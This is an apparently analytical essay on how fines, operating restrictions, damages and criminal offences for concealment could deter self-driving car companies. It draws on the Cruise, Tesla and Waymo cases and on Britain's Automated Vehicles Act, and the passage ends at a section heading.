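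Police may not enforce a law even when it is clear. In 2024, police in Phoenix did not cite the Waymo that went the wrong way through roadworks, although Arizona already allowed officers to cite the company. Officers also need a form that accepts a company's name, an address to send it to, and some reason to think a citation is worth the effort.

A California notice costs the company nothing at first, but it may deter more than a Texas ticket. Suppose a four-week restriction would cost a company $2.5 million, and 50 notices about the same fault would raise the chance of a restriction by ten percentage points. Each notice would then carry an expected cost of $5,000, 25 times the Texas fine. But if the company believed the DMV was ignoring the notices, the expected cost would be close to zero. The DMV could make the threat more believable by publishing how many notices each company receives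 and how the DMV responded.

States can combine fines with action against a company's authorisation to operate. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to have state authorisation before they carry passengers or goods without a human driver, and the state's motor vehicle department can suspend or revoke it. If police sent the department a copy of every ticket, a single breach would produce both a fine and a record that could count against the company's authorisation.

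### Germany's supervisor

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving takes a different approach, giving a person some responsibility for each driverless car. This technical supervisor works remotely and doesn't have to watch the car constantly, but must be able to switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes. For example, if a broken-down lorry blocks a lane and the only way past is to cross a solid white line, the car must stop somewhere safe rather than cross the line without approval. The supervisor can then approve a way round.

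The car's registered keeper, who may be a company, must maintain it and make sure someone carries out the supervisor's duties. The keeper is also liable to people the car injures, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. This liability is limited to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident, twice the limit for an ordinary car, and compulsory insurance covers it. Before a car can operate, the federal motor transport authority must approve the vehicle and a state authority must approve the area where it will drive.

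The German design works best when the supervisor made a decision, such as approving a dangerous manoeuvre, because a court can examine that person's conduct. But if the car misread a red light, the supervisor may not have known until afterwards. German law normally fines the driver for such an offence, not the keeper, so there may be no one to fine. The authorities would then have to rely on their power over the car's approval, much as California relies on its permits.

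A legal duty can also leave the supervisor with the blame for a system they barely control. One supervisor might be responsible for many cars and have only seconds to judge a proposed manoeuvre from a camera image. Fining that person would probably do less to prevent the next mistake than requiring the company to employ more supervisors.

### The Florida verdict against Tesla

People other than regulators can also impose costs on a company. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light, and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing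 beside the vehicle. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

McGee's car was not driverless, and he had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. Tesla argued that he alone had caused the crash. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

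The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla's share of these compensatory damages was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims. Tesla, which had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, said it would appeal. It first asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in February 2026.

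Tesla's total damages, including the punitive award, were 5.7 times its share of the harm. Under Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, that multiple would be right if the company could expect to pay for only about 17.5% of the harm it caused in such crashes. That figure is not absurd, because blame for an Autopilot crash easily falls on the driver, and Tesla had won earlier trials in California. But the jury was not asked to estimate the chance that Tesla would escape liability. Its punitive award probably reflected how badly it thought the company had behaved, which is closer to the anger that Cooter describes.

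Without a driver, nobody in the car could have taken 67% of the blame. A company held responsible for the whole crash would have owed the full $129 million in compensation, about three times Tesla's share, before any punitive damages. Injury claims should therefore give the operator of a driverless fleet a stronger incentive to prevent serious crashes than they give the maker of a driver-assistance system, but they don't apply when a car runs a red light and hits nobody.

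### Comparing fines, restrictions and damages

These cases show large differences in how quickly each kind of sanction arrives and how much it costs the company.

| Sanction | Speed | Size | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for each breach (Texas) | An officer can issue a ticket on the spot | Usually up to $200 plus court costs | Weak for a large fleet, especially if police see few breaches |
| Operating restriction (California) | Six days after the Route 101 incident | Lost fares for as long as it lasts | Stops the dangerous driving at once, but Waymo's repair after the May incidents did not last |
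| Jury damages (Florida) | More than six years after the crash | About $243 million | Strong reason to prevent deaths and serious injuries, but little effect on harmless breaches |

Damages came too late to correct the software in McGee's car. By the time of the verdict, Tesla had updated Autopilot many times, and many of the people who made the original decisions may have moved on. A company can still respond to a future verdict if its lawyers and insurers expect one, but it has to guess the likelihood and size with less to go on than a published fine would give it. The lawsuit did have an advantage over tickets and permits, because the victims could bring it themselves without persuading a regulator to act.

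Operating restrictions were the fastest way to reduce danger, but they cost a company whatever business it loses, which need not match the harm. A ban from one freeway could cost a company all its business if its 50 cars all depend on that road, yet would barely affect a company with 10,000 cars elsewhere. Restrictions also place a lot of trust in officials. If the DMV wrongly banned a safe fleet, the company could wait up to three weeks after requesting a hearing to get one, and would lose fares in the meantime.

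Small fines suit breaches, such as the San Bruno U-turn, that are too minor for a restriction and too harmless for a lawsuit. A human driver would have received a ticket for that turn, and in Texas the company could have received one too. If a Waymo made the same turn in California today, the police could send the company a notice, but the company would face no penalty unless the DMV decided that enough notices had accumulated to justify a restriction.

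## Should penalties fall on the company or on people inside it?

A company acts only through the people who work for it. When a robotaxi makes an illegal U-turn, somebody approved its software and somebody else decided how much to test it. The law could fine the company, fine or imprison those people, or do both. For ordinary traffic breaches there is a good economic argument for penalizing only the company, but the argument is weaker when somebody at the company hides a fault.

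### How a company's penalty reaches its staff

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes will want its staff to prevent that harm. It can promote careful people, withhold bonuses from careless ones and dismiss the worst. It also usually knows who skipped a test better than a court does. The state can therefore penalise the company and let the company deal with its staff.

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, partly accept this. In their example, an accident would do $500,000 of harm, and its chance of happening is 4% if an employee is careless and 1% if the employee is careful. Being careful takes effort worth $2,000 to the employee and reduces expected harm by $15,000, so it is worthwhile. But the most the company can do after an accident is withhold the employee's pay of about $32,000. Carelessness raises the chance of losing that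 pay by three percentage points, an expected loss of about $970, which is less than the value of the effort saved. The employee will take care only if at least about $67,000 is at stake.

If the state can also fine the employee $100,000 after an accident, the employee has about $133,000 at stake. Carelessness then costs the employee $4,000, so care becomes the better choice. The company has to pay higher wages to make up for the effort and the risk of a fine, but its total costs fall from $50,000 to $38,000 per employee because accidents are rarer. Polinsky and Shavell would then reduce the company's own liability by $100,000, so that the company and the employee together pay for the harm only once.

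The state can take more from an employee than the company can because it can jail people who don't pay, while a company has to sue a former employee and then find the money. Many employees are also judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay for the harm they may cause. For example, an engineer whose mistake affects thousands of cars could do millions of pounds of damage. Polinsky and Shavell argue that raising the company's fine above the harm does little about this, because the company already has every reason to control its staff but lacks the means.

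Few red-light breaches need personal penalties. In the earlier example of 1,000 cars, managers have to decide whether the company should spend £2 million a year on a repair. They will consider the company's costs, so a fine of the right size on the company should be enough.

The case for personal penalties is stronger when an employee gains from something that hurts the company later. A manager whose bonus depends on starting a service by December could leave a bad test result out of a safety report, collect the bonus and be working elsewhere by the time the fault injures somebody. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) cites studies that found some corporate crimes to be more common where managers' pay depends on short-term profits.

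### When a fine discourages a company from looking

A company can discipline people only for mistakes it finds, and a penalty can make it reluctant to look for them. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) analysed this problem, and Arlen and Kraakman illustrate it with a firm whose employees may break a rule. If the firm doesn't monitor them, five break the rule and the authorities can expect to catch one, so the firm expects to pay one fine. If it does monitor them, only three break the rule, but monitoring leaves records that the authorities can obtain, which raises the chance of detection from a fifth to a half. The firm then expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. A larger fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

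Arlen and Kraakman were writing mainly about deliberate wrongdoing such as securities fraud, but software faults can create the same problem. Suppose police catch 2% of the 10,000 red lights that the 1,000 cars run each year, and each fine is £25,000, the right size for that rate of detection. The company pays £5 million a year. For £500,000 it could search its cars' recordings for missed signals and repair the most common faults, which would cut the breaches to 6,000. But if the regulator could demand the results, it would know about 90% of those 6,000. The 5,400 fines would come to £135 million, so the company would be better off not searching the recordings.

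Arlen and Kraakman propose a high penalty with a large discount for companies that monitor their staff and report what they find. The discounted penalty shouldn't be zero, because the company would then have no reason to consider the harm it still does when deciding how much to operate. It should follow the h/p formula, which gives £556 per breach at 90% detection. The company would pay about £3 million in fines, equal to the harm from 6,000 breaches, plus £500,000 for the search. That total is £1.5 million less than it would pay if it didn't search.

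American law has used discounts of this kind since 1991, when federal sentencing guidelines began to reduce fines for companies that try to prevent and report crimes. Some states go further and entirely excuse companies that find, disclose and correct their own environmental breaches. Arlen and Kraakman think both approaches are flawed.

Britain could instead make the search compulsory. Under section 14 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers can require companies to collect and share information about their cars. A company that chose not to look would then break a condition of its authorisation, and the fine for that can grow each day. But officials have to know what a company should be looking for. Arlen and Kraakman accept that officials will sometimes get this wrong, but they think even a badly specified duty will produce some monitoring, whereas a plain fine may produce none.

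Very severe penalties, like fixed fines, may discourage companies from monitoring themselves. Hamdani and Klement argue that the threat of destroying a firm can have this effect in professional partnerships, and they cite the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as an example of what a conviction can do. A robotaxi company that expected to lose its authorisation over any serious fault might also prefer not to look for such faults.

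### The choice to report

A company that finds a fault will report it to the regulator if reporting costs no more than the penalty it expects for staying silent, as in the earlier example of the £495 fine. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, make the formal case for lower penalties for those who report themselves. They add that reporting replaces an uncertain penalty with a certain one, which helps people who dislike risk.

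This works well for fines. It works less well when a company reports a danger, because a regulator can waive a fine but shouldn't leave a dangerous product in use as a reward for honesty. Suppose a self-driving car injures a cyclist, and the company's recordings reveal a fault that could recur. If the company reports the fault, the regulator fines it £200,000 and restricts its fleet until the repair is ready, which costs £1 million in lost fares. If the company keeps quiet, there is a 40% chance that the regulator will find out and do the same. Keeping quiet therefore costs £480,000 on average, while reporting costs £1.2 million. Even if the regulator waived the fine, reporting would still cost more, at £1 million.

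An extra penalty for concealment can reverse this. With a 40% chance of discovery, the extra penalty would have to be £1.8 million, bringing the total to £3 million, because 40% of £3 million is £1.2 million. The figure depends heavily on how likely the regulator is to find out.

| Chance of discovery | Expected cost of silence with no extra penalty | Extra penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile |
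|---|---|---|
| 10% | £0.12m | £10.8m |
| 40% | £0.48m | £1.8m |
| 90% | £1.08m | £0.13m |

A company that thought ahead might need less persuading, because a second crash would bring more injury claims and make discovery more likely. But the manager who signs the report may not expect to still work there by then.

### The Cruise case

The robotaxi company Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, had to make this choice in October 2023. On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

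The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash in a video call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, but left out the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but that part would not play. Cruise's written report that day had to cover what happened after the crash, but both that report and a second one on 11 October omitted the dragging. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise gave the agency the full video on 3 October but did not describe the dragging in a report until 3 November.

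California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise then stopped its driverless service across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars, Newsday reported. According to The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back*, Cruise published a blog post on the day of the suspension about "proactively sharing information" with the authorities, and state regulators later judged the post misleading. Cruise's chief executive resigned soon after the suspension.

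The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger services, later considered penalising Cruise for withholding information from it. Cruise offered $75,000, according to the commission's ruling (California Public Utilities Commission, 2024), and eventually agreed to pay $112,500. Claims Journal (2024) reported that this was the maximum, at $7,500 for each of 15 days. The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024). In September 2024, NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also required Cruise to file regular reports for two years, including a list of significant traffic violations that the company knew about, whether or not police had cited them.

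In November 2024, Cruise admitted a federal charge of providing a false record to influence an investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors will not pursue the charge if the company keeps its promises for three years.

The three financial penalties came to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million that Cruise paid the injured woman in a settlement. Losing its permits almost certainly cost Cruise far more. In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

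It is hard to say how much of this was a penalty for concealment. The DMV suspended the permits on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. GM attributed its withdrawal to the cost of expanding the service and to growing competition.

The fines alone would have given Cruise little reason to be honest. Suppose a full report on 3 October would have led to a restriction costing Cruise $1 million. With only the commission's $112,500 penalty, honesty would have been cheaper only if Cruise thought it had at least a 90% chance of being found out. With all three penalties combined, that threshold falls to about 32%.

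The real chance of being caught was probably well above 90%, since the woman survived and NHTSA had the video. Hiding the dragging was so likely to fail that it may not have been a calculated decision. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and errors of judgment, and did not find that the evidence established an intention to mislead regulators. Cruise later admitted a charge that includes that intention. If Quinn Emanuel was right, a larger corporate fine might have changed little, but making one person responsible for comparing the written report with the video might have helped.

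Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for cooperating, but it offered to do so after the government told it about the investigation. Under Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, a company should get the largest discount for coming forward before anybody asks. A discount for helping afterwards saves investigators work, but it also lowers the penalty the next company can expect if it stays silent.

### What a person would have faced

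Prosecutors announced no charges against individuals alongside their agreement with Cruise. They counted it in Cruise's favour that the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. Once Cruise has complied with NHTSA's order, the order releases the company's current and former directors and staff from the agency's civil penalties for Cruise's crash reports. Angelucci and Han note that schemes for companies to report their own wrongdoing often shield the employees involved.

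A person who falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation in the United States can go to prison for up to 20 years. The usual maximum fine for a serious federal crime is $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for a company. Cruise therefore paid twice the usual maximum for an individual, but an individual could also have gone to prison. The driver who first hit the woman and fled committed a crime that carries up to four years in prison in California if the victim's injuries are serious and permanent.

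British courts have jailed people for lying about much smaller matters. In 2013, the former cabinet minister Chris Huhne received an eight-month sentence because his then wife had accepted the penalty points for his speeding offence ten years earlier. The speeding would have brought a small fine and three points. Because he already had nine points, he would also have faced a driving ban.

Lying to investigators is one of the few breaches that a company and a person commit in nearly the same way. Self-driving software can run a red light without anyone intending it, but people write the reports to the regulator. Punishing individuals is therefore much easier to justify for a false report than for a car's bad driving.

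### The British offences

The Automated Vehicles Act follows this distinction. Its traffic infractions lead to civil sanctions on the company, while sections 24 to 27 make hiding safety information a crime for which people can go to prison. These sections will apply to ASDEs and licensed operators once in force.

Under section 24, a company commits an offence if it gives the Secretary of State false or misleading information relevant to the safety of its cars, or fails to provide safety-relevant information when it has to. Information is relevant if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the cars are likely to travel, as information about the dragging in San Francisco surely would. Anyone commits an offence if they destroy, alter or suppress the information to keep it from the Secretary of State. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. A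 company accused of misleading the regulator has a defence if it can prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

Section 25 raises the maximum sentence to 14 years if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result of the kind of danger that the missing information would have revealed. This aggravated offence could apply if a developer's application leaves out tests showing that its cars sometimes fail to notice a person lying in the road, and one of its cars later runs over somebody lying in the road. It would not have applied to Cruise's reports, because the woman had already been injured when Cruise wrote them, but it might have if a second Cruise car had dragged somebody later that month.

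An accused person can escape the aggravated 14-year offence by proving that the earlier concealment no longer had any significant effect on the risk when the crash happened. A manager who hid a test result in March but sent it to the regulator in May, in time for a repair, would have a good defence to that offence if there were a crash in July. This gives people who have already lied some reason to correct the record, as Kaplow and Shavell would recommend, but they would still face the five-year offence, and their answers to the regulator's questions can be used as evidence of the earlier concealment.

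Ministers can require each company to nominate someone, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information it provides. Under section 26, if the company commits the offence, the nominated individual commits it too, unless they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. If Cruise had been operating in Britain, its nominated individual would probably have had to show that somebody checked the report against the video. Under section 27, a senior manager is guilty if they consented to or connived in the offence. Sections 26 and 27 refer only to section 24 and to a lesser offence of ignoring an official notice or giving a misleading response to one, which carries up to two years in prison. But section 25 applies to anyone who has misled the regulator under section 24, so a nominated individual or senior manager could probably face the 14-year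 maximum as well.

The scheme resembles Polinsky and Shavell's recommendation of strict liability for the company and negligence liability for its staff. If a car runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company however careful it was, but an individual who takes proper care avoids punishment. Polinsky and Shavell favour basing prison on negligence because the threat can make people careful without the state having to imprison anyone, as long as courts rarely make mistakes.

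### One penalty for one piece of conduct

Section 36(11) prevents a company from receiving both a conviction under section 24 or 25 and a civil fine for the same conduct. Whichever comes first rules out the other, unless it is overturned or cancelled. The reason is presumably fairness, since paying twice for one false report is harsh and the h/p formula does not support it. In the United States, Cruise paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in a criminal case, largely over the same report. In Britain, a regulator and a court could not both have fined the company for that report.

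Whether the civil fine or the prosecution comes first therefore matters. A civil fine will have a maximum, which ministers have yet to set, whereas a court can impose an unlimited fine on a company. A company that expected prosecution might welcome a quick civil fine, because it would rule out a conviction. If the regulator fined the company in June and found emails in September proving that directors knew about the danger, it would have to cancel the fine before a court could convict the company. The regulator would be wise to consult prosecutors before it fines anyone for withholding information.

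The bar protects only the company. A nominated individual or senior manager could apparently still face prosecution after the company had paid a civil fine, although prosecutors would first have to prove that the company committed the offence. The bar also doesn't affect compliance notices, redress notices or the power to suspend a car's authorisation, so the regulator could use any of these after a conviction.

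### Investigating without blame

The Act's inspectors investigate crashes to find their causes, and under section 61 establishing blame or liability is "no part of that purpose". Their reports may contain facts from which a reader could infer who was at fault, but no opinion about fault. Britain already investigates air, rail and marine accidents this way.

The argument for this approach is that witnesses say less when they are afraid. Suppose a car kills a pedestrian, and inspectors ask an engineer why she approved the software. She may have had doubts that she never wrote down. If her answer could help to convict her, a lawyer will advise her to say as little as possible, and the fault may remain in other companies' cars. Although inspectors can compel her to answer their questions, they can't make her volunteer information they haven't thought to ask for.

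But after a serious crash, many people want more than an explanation. Polinsky and Shavell observe that the public often demands punishment for the individuals responsible when companies cause great harm. Managers influence the employees who commit crimes, which *Criminally Bad Management* (Buell, 2017) gives as a practical reason to hold managers accountable even when they commit no crime themselves. If an investigation only produced recommendations, a careless manager would have little to fear.

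The Act tries to provide both, and the compromise is reasonable. An engineer can tell inspectors about an honest mistake without being judged by them, but she can go to prison for up to two years if she knowingly gives them a false account. The risk is that she won't trust that what she says will stay with the inspectors. They commit an offence if they disclose her account without authority, but ministers can authorise disclosure and will decide in regulations how far courts can use the account. Until those regulations exist, a lawyer could not honestly promise her that it will stay with the inspectors.

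### The risk of scapegoats

If penalties fall on individuals, a company may let a junior employee take the blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. But Uber had not designed its software to account for pedestrians outside crossings, and it had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while that software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

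Engineers could be in the same position. Hundreds of people may have worked on the software that misreads a signal, and the last person to approve it may be the easiest to name. Polinsky and Shavell note that it can be hard to establish who in a team is responsible, and warn that employees who might be wrongly found negligent may take excessive care or avoid worthwhile activities. An engineer who could go to prison for approving an update might refuse to approve even one that fixes a dangerous fault.

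The British offences largely avoid this problem because they punish hiding information, not writing bad software. An engineer who makes an honest mistake commits no offence under section 24, however serious the result. It is also much easier to decide whether somebody withheld a test result than whether they should have designed the test differently. Fear of prosecution would probably lead companies to report too much, but sending a regulator too many reports does less harm than making engineers too cautious to release repairs for vehicles on the road.

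Senior people may still escape too easily. Nothing in the Act requires the nominated individual to be senior, so a company could choose a compliance officer who has no power to delay a launch and depends on others for the facts. Senior managers are guilty only if they consented or connived, so a director who carelessly let a misleading safety report reach the regulator would commit no offence unless they were also the nominated individual. Parliament was stricter about advertising. Under section 80, a director whose neglect lets the company mislead customers about whether a car can drive itself could face up to two years in prison. When ministers write the nomination rules, they could reduce the gap by requiring the nominated individual to have access to the test results and the authority to hold back a report until it is correct.

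## Should AI be judged against a careful human or by a stricter rule?

Few people would dispute that a company deserves a penalty for hiding a safety fault, but it is harder to say what the company owes if it hid nothing and its self-driving car crashed. The law could make the company pay only when the car drove worse than a good human driver would have, or for every crash, however well the car drove. This choice can matter more than the size of the penalty. If a good driver would have avoided only one in five of a fleet's crashes, a company that had to pay for all of them would pay five times as much as under the first rule.

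### The careful and competent driver

Britain has chosen to judge self-driving cars against careful human drivers. The Automated Vehicles Act requires a statement of safety principles, which Parliament has yet to approve. The principles must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without the cars. The Act allows a higher standard, but under the Department for Transport's June 2026 draft, the cars would only have to be as safe as those drivers.

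A careful and competent driver is better than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, as well as capable drivers who are sometimes careless. In a hypothetical city, drivers overall have four crashes per million miles, and careful and competent drivers have two and a half. An automated fleet with three would be safer than the city's average driver but would still fail the British standard, which is based on a careful and competent driver.

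The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission consulted on three safety standards for self-driving cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a "fault accident", or safer than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. In 2025, some respondents to the department still thought "careful and competent" too modest for machines that never get tired. The department answers that nobody has defined a higher standard, that a draft United Nations regulation also uses "careful and competent", and that stricter British rules would delay cars that could make the roads safer.

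The draft describes how a good driver behaves and sets no maximum crash rate. Its ten principles include obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards, driving predictably, responding safely to emergency services and staying within the limits the car was designed for. The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but expects British fleets to be too small at first to produce reliable statistics. Under the draft, a company that compares its cars with people should use data on British drivers "who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules", so a comparison with average drivers in Texas would not be enough.

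The principles are mainly for deciding which cars to authorise, but they may also affect penalties. The transport minister Simon Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that the government may consider them when deciding whether to investigate an incident, whether to impose a sanction and how heavy it should be. A car that runs a red light will commit a traffic infraction whatever the principles contain, but they could help the regulator distinguish a car that crept across an empty junction from one that also failed to slow down for pedestrians. ITS UK, a transport technology industry body, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for clear definitions and objective metrics. Companies have good reason to want these, since the principles may help to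 set their fines. The final text should go to Parliament in 2027.

A human standard doesn't require machines to use the abilities in which they surpass people. The Highway Code gives the typical stopping distance at 30 miles an hour as 23 metres, 9 while the driver reacts and 14 while the car brakes. A self-driving car that reacted in a third of the time would stop in 17 metres. Suppose a child runs into the road 20 metres ahead. A careful and competent driver would hit her, so a self-driving car that also hit her would probably have committed no infraction, even though it had room to stop. The regulator could not fine the company for that crash without a stricter rule.

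### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

How demanding the human standard is depends on how well the machines already drive, and most of the evidence comes from one company. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), is by Waymo's own researchers. It compares crashes over the 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by January 2025 with police-recorded crashes on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo had lower rates of crashes that injured people or set off airbags. The biggest difference was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where its rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Its rate was not significantly higher for any of the 11 crash types.

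*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion. Until June 2025, companies had to report even very minor bumps that a motorist would never mention to the police, so the researchers read 736 crash reports and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its rate was slightly higher than the human rate.

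The researchers also judged who had contributed most to each crash. Of Waymo's 64, they thought its car was the main contributor in five and might have been in another five. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar pattern in federal reports from all the companies that file them. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, driverless cars ran into the vehicle in front about one-eighth as often as somebody ran into them, whereas for human drivers the two happen equally often. Insurance claims, which follow fault more closely than crash counts do, also favour Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a study of 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people in recent cars with modern driver assistance.

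These studies mostly compare Waymo with the average driver, while the British test uses a careful and competent one. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a fleet safe, because the human figure includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. In their data, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, so careful and competent drivers would do better than Waymo only if they crashed less than about a third as often as the average. Some people probably do drive that well, but nobody has measured the crash rate of the careful drivers that the British draft describes.

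Driverless crashes injure people less often partly because a robotaxi on its way to collect somebody has no passenger to hurt. Jang found that 28% of the driverless crashes in the comparison injured somebody, against 66% of the crashes by human drivers. When the driverless car had people in it, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about two-fifths of the difference. Society still benefits if nobody is in the car to be hurt, as long as the empty journeys don't add much traffic.

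A good overall record can also hide a danger to one group. RoSPA, the British accident prevention charity, warned the government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers could mask important differences. For cyclists, Teoh and colleagues counted three Waymo crashes, a rate 19% higher than that of human drivers. With so few cases, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 60% lower than the human rate to more than three times as high. Waymo's *Safety Impact* has a clearer result because it draws on more driving. Over 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, it reports 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists than an average driver would have had. Outsiders can't make these calculations for other companies, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. The crash-rate comparisons by Waymo and the insurance institute also leave out freeways.

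### Who should pay after a crash?

American law usually judges a person who injures someone by negligence, but generally holds the maker of a defective product strictly liable. Abbott (2018) argues in *The Reasonable Computer* that this puts a machine at a disadvantage even when it is safer than a person. A taxi firm pays for a human driver's crash if the driver was careless, but if software drives the taxi, the software's supplier may have to pay even when no reasonable person could have avoided the crash. If driverless cars are already safer than most drivers, the stricter rule could discourage a change that prevents injuries.

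Abbott would therefore let a supplier show that its computer is safer than a reasonable person. A supplier that succeeded would pay only when the computer did something a reasonable person wouldn't have done. For a self-driving car, a court would look at what the car did on the road, much as it would for a human driver, without having to examine the software's design. The supplier would still pay any damages, since a computer has no money.

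In the more radical part of his proposal, Abbott would judge people by what a computer would have done, once computers are safer than people and practical to use instead. A motorist who did her best but hit a cyclist she failed to see in the dark would be liable if a computer would have seen him. She could still choose to drive, but she would have to pay for any harm her mistakes caused. In time, courts would judge computers against other computers as well.

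Until they do, Abbott's rule gives a company little reason to prevent crashes that a good human could not have avoided, such as the one with the child 20 metres ahead. Negligence also does little to limit how much a company drives. Wagner's *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?* cites a 1980 article by the economist Steven Shavell, which showed that negligence and strict liability can both make people careful, but only strict liability also makes them consider how much of a risky activity to do. *Just Strict Liability* objects on moral grounds, arguing that we fail other people when we hand their care to a machine that can't perceive or act as a human would, even if the decision is reasonable. On that view, the company should compensate the child's family even though its car drove as well as a person.

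Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, two American law professors, propose removing the question of fault. Manufacturers would pay for injuries that arise from the operation of automated cars, and injured people would give up the ordinary right to sue. The model is workers' compensation, which pays employees for injuries at work regardless of who was careless. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* explains the premise that careless driving will become a minor cause of accidents once automated cars dominate the roads. Courts would then gain little from long arguments about fault, and victims would get their money sooner.

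On today's roads, the scheme would mostly charge manufacturers for other people's driving. In Teoh and colleagues' study, Waymo's car was not the main contributor to 54 of its 64 crashes. If a drunk driver hits a stationary robotaxi, making the manufacturer pay won't deter drunk driving, and the manufacturer can do little to prevent the crash. Abraham and Rabin intend their scheme for a later period, so this is an objection to adopting it early. Even in that period, a manufacturer would have to pay for the injuries of a pedestrian who ran in front of a car that could not stop in time.

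Mark Geistfeld, an American expert on accident law, proposed in 2017 keeping product liability but judging a self-driving car by its whole fleet's performance. He reasoned that because the cars share software, test results for thousands of them reveal more about the design than one crash does. If testing before sale showed that the system would cut crashes by at least half compared with ordinary cars, its design would count as reasonably safe. A manufacturer that had also warned buyers of the remaining risk would owe nothing for a crash in which the system worked as intended. It would still be strictly liable if the system malfunctioned, for example because of a programming error or hacking.

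Waymo's cars would comfortably pass Geistfeld's test because they crash 68% less often than human drivers in the areas studied, yet they repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. A good average should not excuse a fault that the company knows about and could repair. Geistfeld's proposal is about damages, but a regulator that set fines by a fleet's overall record would make the same mistake.

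In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2020) concludes that ordinary strict liability would do almost nothing to reduce accidents once nearly all cars drive themselves. A hypothetical collision suggests why. Two driverless cars from different companies collide, and each side suffers £50,000 of harm. Without liability, each side loses £50,000. If each company has to compensate the other side, each pays £50,000 and receives £50,000, so each side still loses £50,000. Neither company takes account of the full £100,000 of harm, although either could have prevented it by making its car safer.

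Shavell proposes that the parties pay damages to the state, so that the payments don't cancel out. If each side bears its own £50,000 loss and pays the state for the other's, both face the full £100,000. This is close to a fine equal to the harm, except that nobody has to prove a breach. The victims would have to rely on their own insurance for compensation. Both sides would also save money by agreeing not to report the crash. Ordinary damages don't create this temptation, because the victim wants to be paid. Robotaxis that record and report their crashes would reduce the problem, but private owners of self-driving cars might be harder to monitor.

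### The same mileage under different rules

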